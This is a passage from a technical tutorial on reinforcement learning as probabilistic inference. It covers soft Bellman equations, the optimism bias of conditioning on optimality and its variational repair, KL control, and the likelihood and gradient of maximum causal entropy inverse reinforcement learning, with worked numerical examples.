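Nobody ever observes it. The planner assumes that the answer is "yes" at every step and computes the probability of everything else on that assumption. Multiplying the probabilities of "yes" along a path adds up its rewards, so

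p(path | all yes) ∝ P(s₁) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · exp(Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ))

Replacing the exponential with a different function leads to a different planner. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) point out that the cross-entropy method, a common way of planning by sampling and selection, corresponds to an optimality variable that is "yes" whenever the total reward passes a threshold.

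If each action has only one possible outcome, the transition probabilities are 1 along every possible path. A path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a path with a total reward 1 lower than another's is less probable by a factor of e, or about 2.718.

Listing every path is impractical, and the planner wants a policy anyway. Message passing gets one by working backwards from the last step. Let βₜ(s,a) be the probability that every step from t onwards is "yes" after action a in state s, and let βₜ(s) be the same probability before the agent has chosen an action. Then

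βₜ(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · βₜ₊₁(s′)

βₜ(s) = Σₐ p(a|s) · βₜ(s,a)

At the last step, βₜ(s,a) is exp(r(s,a)). The factor p(a|s) is the action prior, the probability of each action before conditioning on optimality. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given that all remaining steps are "yes" is p(a|s) · βₜ(s,a)/βₜ(s). Earlier steps don't affect this probability because the process is Markov.

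Levine makes the prior uniform, so the policy is simply proportional to βₜ(s,a). Now define Q as the logarithm of βₜ(s,a) and V as log Σₐ exp Q. With certain outcomes, the sum over next states has only one term, and taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations without discounting. Matching features with the most random policy and conditioning on success give the same equations, though the derivations are quite different. If a sure payoff of 0 replaces the gamble in the running example, the messages are e¹ and e⁰ and the safe action has a probability of 73.1%, as before.

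The model treats exp(r) as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. Levine's remedy is to subtract the largest reward from all of them. With the original gamble and θ = 1, the payoffs 1, 2 and −2 become −1, 0 and −4, and the probabilities of "yes" are 0.368, 1 and 0.018. This is harmless when all paths have the same length, but if a task can end early, the subtraction adds a penalty at every step, which favours ending sooner. Alternatively, the planner can weight each path by the exponential of its reward and normalise at the end, without treating exp(r) as a probability. Ziebart set up the problem this way.

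The uniform prior also gives each of n actions a factor of 1/n, which lowers the logarithm of βₜ(s) by log n. This can make a difference only if the number of actions varies between states or the length varies between paths. In the earlier variant with two equivalent buttons, the soft policy plays safe 84.5% of the time, but with a uniform prior the probability stays at 73.1%, because the average of two equal messages is the same as either one. As Levine notes, a planner can absorb any prior into the reward, so adding log n to the reward in a state with n actions restores the exact soft values. The figures below use a factor of 1 for each action, which has the same effect.

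### An agent that plans on good luck

When outcomes are uncertain, the sum over next states no longer has a single term, and the logarithm of the message becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · exp V(s′)

The soft Bellman equation has a plain average of V(s′) there instead. The logarithm of an average exponential is never smaller than the plain average, and the two are equal only if every outcome has the same value. For the gamble, the plain average is 0, while the new formula gives log(½e² + ½e⁻²) = log cosh 2 = 1.325. The safe action is still worth 1, so the probability of choosing it falls from 73% to 42%.

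The path probabilities reveal where the extra value comes from.

| Path | Soft policy | Conditioned on "yes" | Actual results of the conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73% | 42% | 42% |
| Gamble and win | 13% | 57% | 29% |
| Gamble and lose | 13% | 1% | 29% |
| Average payoff | 0.73 | 1.54 | 0.42 |

In the conditioned distribution, the agent wins the gamble with probability 57%, although no policy can win it more than half the time. Among the paths that include a gamble, 98% are wins. This is sound as inference, because an observer who learned that a gambler's step had been "optimal" should conclude that the coin probably landed well. But it is a mistake to use the result as a policy, because the agent has to choose before the coin lands and its choice does not affect the coin. An agent that follows this policy plans for an average payoff of 1.54 but earns only 0.42.

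A larger θ makes this worse. At θ = 5, the soft policy plays safe 99.3% of the time, much as a strict maximiser would. The conditioned policy plays safe only 1.3% of the time, because the best outcome dominates the average of the exponentials. The conditioned policy prefers the gamble whenever θ is above about 0.61.

Conditioning distorts even discounting, because it treats the 1 − γ chance that the task stops as another random outcome that can go in the agent's favor. If γ = 0.9 and the next state is worth 10, the soft Bellman equation counts it as 9, while the conditioned one counts it as 9.89, as if the task were almost sure to continue. A next state worth −10 counts as −9 in the soft Bellman equation but only −2.30 in the conditioned one, which now treats the task as almost sure to stop.

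An ordinary planner can score the gamble by its average payoff of 0, since its choices depend only on expected reward. Doing the same here before defining the optimality variable restores the 73.1%, but only because nothing follows the gamble. If the coin also determined which choices the agent had next, the inference would still average the exponential of V over the coin's outcomes.

The maximum entropy model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues fitted to taxi routes in 2008 has the same weakness. It makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, with transition probabilities as extra factors when outcomes are uncertain, which is the same formula as Levine's distribution over paths. Gleave and Toyer prove that it agrees with the causal model if the starting state is fixed and every action has a certain outcome. For drivers choosing roads, that is a reasonable approximation.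 In general, moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential turns them into costs:

exp(Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ))

An outcome with a probability of ½ incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.693, and a large enough reward outweighs that penalty. An observer who fits this model to the demonstrator's choices will therefore infer a different θ than one who fits the causal model.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the failure with RiskyPath, a small problem simplified from an example in Ziebart's thesis. A sure route reaches a goal worth 1 in two moves. A shortcut reaches it in one move half the time, and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The sure route always has the higher expected return, but the path model gives the shortcut a higher probability if γ is small enough. The threshold is 1 − log 2, or about 0.307, if the reward for the first move is not discounted. At γ = 0.1, the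 shortcut has a probability of 55%, although its expected return is −49.5 against 0.1 for the sure route. Even without discounting, its probability is one third. Making the bad outcome worse would not help, because the exponential of −100 is already practically zero.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine repairs the model with variational inference, using KL divergence to measure the fit. The restricted family consists of the path distributions that a real agent could produce:

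q(path) = P(s₁) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · π(aₜ|sₜ)

The starting distribution and the transition probabilities are the true ones, and only the policy π is free. Let Z be the total weight of all paths, so that log Z is the log evidence, the logarithm of the probability that every step is "yes", up to a constant. For any q, Jensen's inequality gives

log Z ≥ E_q[log P(s₁) + Σₜ (log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) + r(sₜ,aₜ)) − log q(path)]

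Since q contains the same starting and transition probabilities, they cancel:

log Z ≥ E_q[Σₜ (r(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

The right side is the expected return plus the causal entropy, so the soft policy maximises it. The future term is now the plain average of V over next states, instead of an average of exponentials, because q draws those states from the true dynamics.

For the demonstrator, the bound is the soft value, 1.313, and the exact log evidence is log(e + cosh 2) = 1.869. The difference, 0.556, is the KL divergence from the soft policy's distribution over paths to the conditioned one. The bound and the log evidence omit the same constant. With the rewards shifted to be non-positive and a uniform action prior, they would be −1.380 and −0.824.

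The variational family is restricted here because the agent's choices do not affect how the coin lands. In most applications of variational inference, the family is restricted to limit computation, and a smaller gap is better. Here the exact distribution was easy to compute, and a richer family that let q bias the coin would close the gap completely but bring back the policy that plays safe only 42% of the time.

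After the repair, the soft policy is the one whose paths, with the transition probabilities held fixed, come closest to the paths that are likely given that every step was optimal. This differs from ordinary conditioning, which would give the probability of each action given that every step was optimal. Levine concedes that the repair is "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the convenient graphical-model framework. But the same method can handle other limits on an agent, such as a policy that must be Gaussian or one that depends only on part of the state.

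### When a controller can pay for its luck

For some problems, the optimistic equations are exactly right. The best-known link between control and inference concerns systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. According to *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009), finding the best control for such a system is mathematically equivalent to Kalman smoothing, a standard method for estimating a system's states from noisy measurements. The value function corresponds to the logarithm of the smoother's backward message. Kappen extended this relation to a class of non-linear continuous systems in 2005, and Emanuel Todorov extended it to a class of discrete ones in 2007. In 2008, Todorov showed that the Bellman equation for these discrete problems is a form of message passing.

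In this approach, known as KL control, the controller does not pick from a list of actions. It directly chooses a distribution over next states, p(s′|s), and pays a cost for departing from the passive dynamics q(s′|s), which describe how the system moves if left alone. Kappen and colleagues set that cost equal to the KL divergence from p to q. If C is the total cost of the states along a path, the controller's whole expected cost is then a single divergence,

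KL(p ‖ q · exp(−C))

The best choice is p = q · exp(−C)/Z, and its cost is −log Z. One backward pass of messages computes both, without alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it.

Suppose the demonstrator's passive behaviour is to choose either action with equal probability and, after gambling, to toss a fair coin. A controller that can alter all of these probabilities, subject to the stated penalty, should make the probability of taking the safe action 42%, of gambling and winning 57%, and of gambling and losing 1%. These are the conditioned figures from the table above, but this controller actually achieves the average payoff of 1.54 because it can bias the coin. Subtracting the penalty of 0.36 for changing the probabilities leaves 1.18.

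KL control therefore suits systems in which noise and control act through the same channel. The central assumption of *Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization* (2021) is that all randomness in the dynamics comes from noise on the control input. An unevenly firing thruster would fit this assumption, since a different setting could have produced any push that the noise produces. In continuous time with Gaussian noise, the KL divergence becomes a quadratic control cost. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, trace this result to Girsanov's theorem. Kappen and colleagues weight the cost by the inverse of the noise variance, which penalizes steering less in directions where the noise is larger. The assumption does not hold for randomness that control cannot influence, such as the weather around a ship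 or the outcome of a coin toss.

Where the assumption holds, approximate inference can handle problems too large for exact methods. Kappen and colleagues planned how to stack blocks by moving one at a time to a neighbouring position. An exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for four blocks, six positions and 11 steps. An approximate inference method handled 40 blocks, eight positions and 80 steps in about 27 megabytes, but it took around an hour per step, and they could not check the answer against an exact one. Continuous systems are harder. In *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014) describe the direct use of KL control in such systems as limited, and instead map continuous robot states onto a smaller set of discrete hidden states.

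### Which entropy to count

Researchers use the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) writes each one as maximising the expected logarithm of a path's weight plus an entropy term, and only the entropy term differs. Marginal inference, which sums over all paths as Levine's messages do, includes the entropy of both actions and outcomes. Finding the single most probable path includes no entropy. The paper's "planning inference" includes the entropy of outcomes given actions but leaves out the causal entropy, Σₜ H(aₜ|sₜ).

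Planning inference finds the policy with the highest exponential utility,

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward and λ is a positive number that sets the appetite for risk. As λ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary expected reward. In the running example, the methods disagree as follows.

| Method | Value | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 1.869 | safe 42% of the time |
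| Planning inference, λ = 1 | 1.325 | always gamble |
| Most probable path | 1.307 | gamble and win |
| Levine's repair | 1.313 | safe 73% of the time |
| Planning inference, λ close to 0 | 1.000 | always safe |

Leaving out the causal entropy stops the agent from randomising but does not reduce its optimism. At λ = 1, an agent using planning inference gambles every time. The optimism disappears only as λ approaches 0, when the penalty for departing from the true dynamics becomes infinitely large relative to the reward gained.

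*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) presents removing the action entropy as a cure for optimistic inference that penalises plans relying on fortunate outcomes and leaves an objective equivalent to maximising expected reward. That equivalence holds if the approximate dynamics equal the true ones. If they are free to differ, the objective still contains a divergence between the two, which penalises reliance on luck but does not rule it out. At λ = 1 the gamble is still optimal despite this penalty, so the planner still needs Levine's constraint or a very small λ.

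The type of inference matters more as the environment becomes more random. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested 5,000 randomly generated problems that were small enough to solve exactly for comparison. Their approximate version of planning inference beat every other type when outcomes were very random, but it did worse than finding the most probable path exactly when outcomes were nearly certain. Marginal MAP inference, a strong competitor, looks for the best fixed sequence of actions, so its plans cannot adapt to what happens. In a problem where the agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react, an agent using marginal MAP inference did so and earned 0.33, while one using planning inference kept its ability to react and earned 1. On six domains from a 2011 planning competition, planning inference had a clear advantage in the two with appreciable randomness and was competitive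 in the other four.

Another approach changes what the planner infers. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) assigns each deterministic policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. This averages over random outcomes before exponentiating, so optimism never arises. The policy that always plays safe has an expected return of 1 and the one that always gambles has 0, so their probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%. For a single choice, the result always matches the soft policy.

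Inference over policies and the soft policy differ when the agent can revisit a state. In Tolpin's example, one action ends the task with a reward of 1. The other earns nothing and is equally likely to send the agent back to the start or end the task. Inference over policies gives the rewarding action a probability of 73%, regardless of how likely the other action is to send the agent back. The soft policy gives it 55%, because going back to the start means another random choice, and the soft value includes the entropy of that choice. An agent that draws a whole policy and sticks to it would also make the same choice each time it came back to the start, whereas an agent following the soft policy draws a new action each time. Tolpin's method likewise gives no bonus for the two equivalent buttons.

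The algorithm can still reintroduce optimism. Tolpin approximates the distribution with particles, each of which simulates one policy, and periodically replaces low-scoring particles with copies of high-scoring ones. If every particle has its own random outcomes, this selects for lucky particles as well as good policies. Tolpin tested this on a slippery grid where the agent starts next to a swamp with a reward of −5. When all particles shared the same random outcomes, the resulting policy mostly moved away from the swamp, as it should. When each particle had its own, the policy frequently made a riskier move.

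### What the agent does not know

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows the rewards and the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning it usually has to discover them, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that control as inference leaves this out. In general, the distribution over actions is not closely related to the probability the agent should assign, given its data, to each action being best, even though it looks like a posterior and the word "optimality" suggests that it gives this probability.

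Their example has N actions, each with a fixed reward. Action 1 gives 1, action 2 gives either +2 or −2, and every other action gives 0.999. The agent initially considers the two possible rewards for action 2 equally likely. The rewards resemble those of the running example, but here action 2 gives the same reward every time, so one try reveals which it is. If enough rounds remain, the agent should try action 2 immediately, because at worst it gets −2 once instead of 1, a loss of 3.

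A soft policy uses only action 2's expected payoff, which is 0. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, it chooses action 2 with a probability of 0.37%, so it takes about 270 rounds on average to try it. A lower temperature makes the wait longer, and a higher one brings the policy closer to choosing uniformly, which still takes about N rounds with N actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the methods by regret, the total reward lost relative to an agent that took the best action from the start.

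| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible learner | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows at least in proportion to N |

Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one, so it tries action 2 half the time until it learns the answer. K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced in 2018, stays closer to control as inference. It keeps the soft maximum over actions but replaces the expected value of each action with

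(1/β) · log E[exp(βQ)]

where β is the inverse of the temperature and the expectation is over the agent's uncertainty about Q. For action 2 with β = 1, this is log cosh 2 = 1.325, precisely the value that misled the conditioned agent. Optimism about a coin that the agent will toss afresh every time is a mistake. Optimism about a fixed unknown is useful, because acting on it produces information. With 100 actions and β = 10, K-learning tries action 2 on 99% of rounds until it knows the answer, while a soft policy at the same temperature has a chance of less than one in two million.

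In larger problems, K-learning approximates this with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries an action in a given state, and it takes a plain average over random transitions. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested it on DeepSea, a grid in which the only large reward lies at the end of a long run of correct moves, each with a small penalty. K-learning and Thompson sampling performed well as the grid grew, both with tables and neural networks, but soft Q-learning did not.

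The objection applies to agents that are still learning. A planner with a correct model has nothing to explore. Ziebart and colleagues assume known transition probabilities, so the objection does not affect their equations. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms derived from control as inference often work extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty, but they reject reading the action probabilities as beliefs about which action is best.

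Nuijten and colleagues build the value of information into the objective instead. They work in active inference, an approach from neuroscience in which an agent seeks both preferred outcomes and information. They show that the information-seeking part amounts to further entropy terms, some of which favour actions expected to be informative about unknown parameters of the environment. In three grid worlds, the full objective outperformed versions that lacked either the planning correction or the information-seeking terms. Some of the worlds included a sensing action that was useful only for learning the unknown parameters. An earlier method that alternated between updating beliefs and updating the information-seeking terms failed to find this action, but the new method, which optimises both together, found it.

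## The duality that gives a likelihood and a gradient

An observer can infer reward weights from recorded behaviour by choosing either the weights whose soft policy matches the demonstrator's feature expectations or the weights that make the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood). When the reward is a weighted sum of features, both methods give the same weights. This equivalence is a classical result about maximum-entropy distributions for a single choice, and it extends to sequences of choices because the soft values cancel along each path.

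### Two problems with one answer

"Duality" has its meaning from optimisation here. The primal problem is the one that Ziebart and colleagues posed, which is to find the policy with the most causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. Its variables are the action probabilities. The dual problem has the reward weights as its variables instead. For any weights θ, the dual function is

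g(θ) = max_π [H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_E)]

The maximum is over all policies, whether they match or not. For a policy that matches, μ(π) − μ_E is zero and the bracket equals the policy's entropy, so g(θ) is at least that large. Every θ therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of any matching policy, and the dual problem is to find the lowest such bound.

Apart from the constant θ · μ_E, the maximisation over policies is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and its best total is the soft value of the starting state (averaged over starting states if there are several). So

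g(θ) = V_θ(s₀) − θ · μ_E

Planning from a reward is thus the inner step of inferring one.

The lowest bound is exact, a property called strong duality. At the minimum of g, the gradient derived below is zero, so the soft policy for θ matches the demonstrator. That policy's entropy then equals the bound, so no matching policy can have higher entropy. The argument requires g to reach its minimum at a finite θ. It doesn't require the primal problem to be convex in the action probabilities, and Gleave and Toyer point out that the problem is not.

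Control theorists also use "duality" for a different relationship. In control–estimation duality, the equations for steering a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost have the same form as those for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. The equivalence between control and Kalman smoothing is an example. In these cases the cost is known from the start rather than inferred from behaviour. The Lagrangian duality relates two problems about the same demonstrator, one solved by a policy and the other by a reward.

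### The likelihood of a demonstration

The probability of a recorded path is the product of its transition probabilities and its action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the rest adds a constant to the log-likelihood, which can be left out. Since log π = Q − V, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrator's paths is

L(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · (Qₜ(sₜ,aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ))]

Gleave and Toyer include the factor γᵗ to keep the link with the discounted entropy. Replacing Q with its definition gives

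L(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · (θ · φ(sₜ,aₜ) + γ · Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ))]

Every soft value after the first now appears twice, with a plus sign in the term for the step before and a minus sign in its own, both times multiplied by the same power of γ. These pairs cancel, which leaves

L(θ) = θ · μ_E − V_θ(s₀)

The log-likelihood is the demonstrator's expected return under the guessed weights, minus the soft value of the starting state. It equals −g(θ), where g is the dual function, so maximising the likelihood is the same problem as minimising g.

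The second term stops the observer from explaining behaviour with a reward that is high everywhere. If every path has the same length, adding a constant to the reward of each step raises the demonstrator's return and the soft value by the same amount, so the likelihood does not change. A reward raises the likelihood only if it favours what the demonstrator did over what they could have done instead.

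In the gambling example, the likelihood of seven safe choices and three gambles was about 0.0022 when the chance of a safe choice was 73.1%. The new formula gives the same answer without multiplying action probabilities. With θ = 1, the seven safe choices have a total reward of 7 and the three gambles have an expected reward of 0. The ten soft values of 1.313 add up to 13.13, so the likelihood is exp(7 − 13.13), or about 0.0022.

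Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, proved that the two problems are dual for discounted tasks with no final step. (Their theorem states that the best log-likelihood equals the highest entropy, but by their own proof it equals minus the entropy.)

### The gradient

To improve θ, the observer needs to know how V_θ(s₀) changes with it. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the action probabilities, so

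∇Vₜ(s) = Σₐ πₜ(a|s) · ∇Qₜ(s,a)

∇Qₜ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · ∇Vₜ₊₁(s′)

These are the equations for the expected return of a fixed policy, with features in place of rewards. Following them to the end of the task gives the policy's feature expectations, μ(π_θ), and therefore

∇L(θ) = μ_E − μ(π_θ)

This is Theorem 2 of Ziebart and colleagues. Gleave and Toyer write the same difference with the opposite sign because they minimise g instead of maximising L. The observer raises the weight on motorway miles if taxi drivers cover more of them than the current weights predict, and lowers the weight on hard left turns if the drivers make fewer than predicted.

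Changing θ also changes the policy, but the gradient has no term for this. The soft policy already maximises return plus entropy for the current θ, so a small change to the policy does not affect that total to first order. The observer therefore does not have to differentiate through the planner, which would be much harder than running it.

Ziebart and colleagues' procedure computes the gradient in two passes. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equations. A forward pass starts from the distribution over starting states and computes how often the policy takes each action in each state at each time. Summing the features, weighted by these frequencies, gives μ(π_θ). The observer computes the demonstrator's averages only once but has to plan again for every gradient step. When the environment is too large for this, the observer has to estimate the gradient from samples.

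Planning less often saves time, but the policy still has to be updated as the weights change. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, describes the search as a game between a policy and a cost function, and warns that the objective is linear in the cost while the policy stays fixed. A linear function has no maximum, so the weights would grow forever. In the gambling example, an observer who kept predicting a 50% chance of each action would see a payoff 0.231 higher than predicted at every step and would keep raising θ past 1 without limit.

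### Recovering θ from the gambles

The demonstrator's average payoff is 0.731. For any θ, the soft value of the starting state is log(e^θ + 1), so the dual function is log(e^θ + 1) − 0.731 · θ.

| θ | Soft value | Dual function g | Predicted payoff | Gradient of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 0.92 | 1.258 | 0.583 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.582 | 0.731 | 0 |
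| 2 | 2.127 | 0.665 | 0.881 | −0.150 |

An observer with no idea of θ might start at 0, where the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5. The gradient there is 0.231, which is positive, so θ is too low. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which here is the variance of the choice, p · (1 − p), or 0.25. The first step therefore reaches 0.231/0.25 = 0.92. There the gradient is 0.015 and the curvature is 0.203, so the second step reaches 0.999. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 1 reaches only 0.91 after ten steps.

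The minimum of the dual function is 0.582, which is the entropy of the 73.1/26.9 split. The other values in that column are looser upper bounds on the entropy of a matching policy.

The path model that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes in 2008 gives a very different answer for the same data. Its gradient is also a difference between observed and predicted features, but it makes its prediction with path probabilities proportional to exp(θ · payoff) times the transition probabilities. The predicted payoff is then

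(e^θ + 2 · sinh 2θ) / (e^θ + cosh 2θ)

This equals 0.731 when θ is about 0.11, so the observer would conclude that the demonstrator cares about money only about one-ninth as much as they really do. The fitted model has the demonstrator playing safe only 52% of the time. It makes up the missing payoff by having gambles win 61% of the time, although the coin is fair. No value of θ fixes this, because the model plays safe at most 53.3% of the time. Raising θ gives more weight to the safe payoff, but it increases the weight on a winning gamble even more. Over 100 typical runs, the recorded paths would be about 19,000 times less probable under the fitted path model than under the causal one.

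### One peak, if the reward is linear

The soft value V_θ(s₀) is the maximum of θ · μ(π) + H(π) over all policies π. For a fixed policy, this expression is affine in θ, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. The log-likelihood is a linear function minus this convex one, so it is concave and every local maximum is global. With suitable step sizes, gradient ascent can therefore reach the best weights from any starting point. Several rewards may still fit equally well, because the maximum need not be unique.

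Neither the cancellation of soft values nor the gradient depends on the reward being linear. If a neural network computes the reward r_θ(s,a), its derivatives with respect to the weights take the place of the features:

∇L(θ) = E_E[Σₜ γᵗ · ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ · ∇r_θ(sₜ,aₜ)]

The first average is over the demonstrator's paths, and the second is over the soft policy's paths. An observer can therefore train a reward network in much the same way as a list of weights. The likelihood is concave in the reward, but a network's output is generally not a linear function of its weights, so the likelihood is generally not concave in those weights.

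The problem arises even with one weight. Suppose the observer writes the reward in the gambling example as θ² times the payoff. The likelihood then has peaks at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and a minimum between them at θ = 0. The gradient is zero at that minimum, so a search that starts there never moves, and the model keeps predicting a fair coin. Zeng and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, even for non-linear rewards, but that point is guaranteed to be the best fit only when the reward is linear.

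Gleave and Toyer note that non-linear rewards, such as those given by a network, lose the method's original justification from maximum entropy and feature matching, although they still seem to work well in practice. If the network's last layer is a weighted sum, the policy at a peak of the likelihood still matches the demonstrator's average for every input to that layer. But training determines those inputs, and nothing ensures that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of an equal return requires.

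### Discounting and luck

With a discount factor γ below 1, L(θ) is not the logarithm of a probability. Gleave and Toyer's "discounted likelihood" raises the probability of each action at step t to the power γᵗ, which brings later probabilities closer to 1. Suppose a demonstrator makes two choices, each between two equally likely actions, and γ is 0.9. Each of the four possible paths has a discounted likelihood of 0.5 · 0.5^0.9 = 0.268, so they add up to 1.07 instead of 1.

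L(θ) is therefore better described as a score that gives less weight to later choices. At γ = 0.9, a choice 22 steps into the task counts about a tenth as much as the first. The ordinary likelihood weights all choices equally and is a probability, but if an observer uses it, the soft values cancel only partly. A term −(1 − γ) · V remains at every step after the first, and the gradient is no longer the difference in feature expectations.

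The cancellation also depends on the demonstrations following the true transition probabilities. Q contains the average soft value over all possible next states, whereas a recorded path contains only the state that occurred. The differences average out over the demonstrator's whole distribution of paths, but usually not over a finite number of recordings. Gleave and Toyer describe the step as a reasonable approximation for large enough datasets.

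With little data, the difference can be large. For the observer whose three recorded gambles all won, no policy matches the average payoff, so the gradient formula raises θ without limit. But the likelihood of the choices alone peaks at θ = 0.85.

Less extreme luck still adds noise. The demonstrator's payoff varies much more from run to run than their choice does, because the payoff also depends on the coin. With 100 runs, the standard error of θ is roughly 0.57 if the observer uses average payoffs and 0.23 if they use the choices and the known odds. Both errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so an observer using payoffs would need about six and a half times as many runs to be as accurate as one using choices.

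In longer tasks, an observer can get the same benefit by computing the likelihood one choice at a time. For each choice, the gradient is the model's expected features after the recorded action minus its expected features before it. However, this likelihood may not be concave. Suppose a demonstrator can either stop or toss a coin, where heads leads to a choice between payoffs of +1 and −1, and tails ends the task with a payoff of 0. In the only recording, the demonstrator tossed the coin and got tails. The probability of tossing is 59% at θ = 0 and 73% at both θ = 2 and θ = −2. The toss is therefore evidence that the demonstrator cares about the payoff, but not about whether they want it high or low. The likelihood has a minimum at θ = 0, and the observer needs recordings in which the coin landed heads to tell whether θ is positive or negative.

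### A noisy pilot and a car mechanic

In Ziebart and colleagues' helicopter experiment, maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the five noisy flights optimal. Maximum causal entropy only has to match the demonstrations' average features. Any policy matches the feature expectations of its own behaviour, so demonstrations don't need to be optimal for a match to exist. The helicopter's cost was a quadratic function of its state and controls, and the features were squares and products of those variables. A policy that matches their averages therefore has the demonstrator's expected cost under any quadratic cost function.

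Ziebart and colleagues then dropped the randomness and used the controller that was strictly optimal for the learned cost. It always did at least as well as the demonstrator on the true cost, and often better. This is because, when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the soft policy takes the optimal action for the learned cost plus Gaussian noise. Removing the noise makes the helicopter stray less, which cannot raise a quadratic cost that penalises straying. The soft policy does as well as the demonstrator, so the noiseless controller does no worse.

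The guarantee for the noiseless controller doesn't hold in general. In other problems, a strict maximiser may exploit small errors in the learned weights and do worse than the demonstrator. The experiment was also favourable because the demonstrator really was an optimal controller with random noise. The observer matches the average of only five flights, which may differ from the pilot's long-run average.

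In another simulation, Ziebart and colleagues modeled a car mechanic diagnosing an engine that would not start. At each step the mechanic could test or repair a component, and each action had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a time requirement. They generated the data by adding Gaussian noise to the value of each action under the optimal policy and choosing the action with the highest result. This differs slightly from the soft policy, so the model was slightly wrong. It still predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on how often each action had occurred before, even with a tenth of the training data. The same few reward weights apply to every situation the mechanic might face, whereas action frequencies have to be estimated separately for each one. The frequency model is a weak competitor, though, because it doesn't account for the mechanic's reasons for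 acting.

### Matching every state and action

Feature matching constrains only the features the observer chose. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) analyzed the case where the reward can be any function of the state and action. This is the same as giving every state–action pair its own feature, which counts how often the pair occurs. The demonstrator's feature expectations are then its occupancy measure.

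They use costs, which are negative rewards, and add a convex penalty ψ(c), known as a regulariser, to keep the inferred cost from fitting accidents in the data. The observer chooses the cost function c that maximises

−ψ(c) + min_π [E_π[c] − H(π)] − E_E[c]

where E_π[c] and E_E[c] are the expected total costs of the policy and the demonstrator. Without ψ, this is −g(θ) again, with each pair's cost as a separate weight.

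If x_π and x_E are the two occupancy measures, the difference in expected cost is Σ (x_π − x_E) · c. The whole expression is convex in x_π and concave in c, so the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. Taking the maximum over costs first gives

ψ*(x_π − x_E) = max_c [Σ (x_π − x_E) · c − ψ(c)]

which is known as the convex conjugate of ψ. Inferring a cost and then planning with it therefore produces the policy that solves

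minimise ψ*(x_π − x_E) − H(π)

Only one such policy exists because the causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, restates the result in this form.

An observer who infers a reward and plans with it is choosing a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, and the regulariser determines how that closeness is measured.

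| Costs that the regulariser allows | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|
| Any cost, without penalty | match the occupancy measure exactly |
| Any weighted sum of features | match the feature expectations exactly |
| Weighted sums with weights of length 1 or less | keep the distance between feature expectations small |
| Weighted averages of features | keep the largest excess on any one feature small |
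| Any negative cost, with Ho and Ermon's penalty | keep the occupancy measures hard to tell apart |

The second row is maximum causal entropy IRL as Ziebart and colleagues posed it. The third is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an entropy bonus. In the last three rows, allowing some mismatch gives the policy more entropy.

With no penalty, the policy is the demonstrator's own, because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. In the gambling example it plays safe 73.1% of the time, which the observer already knew. A reward is more useful when something changes. If the safe payoff fell to 0.5, an observer who had inferred θ = 1 would predict that the demonstrator plays safe 62.2% of the time. A separate cost for each action could not give this prediction, because the safe action's cost would not depend on its payoff. Zeng and colleagues likewise want accurate rewards as well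 as good imitation, because the reward can predict behaviour when the environment's dynamics change.

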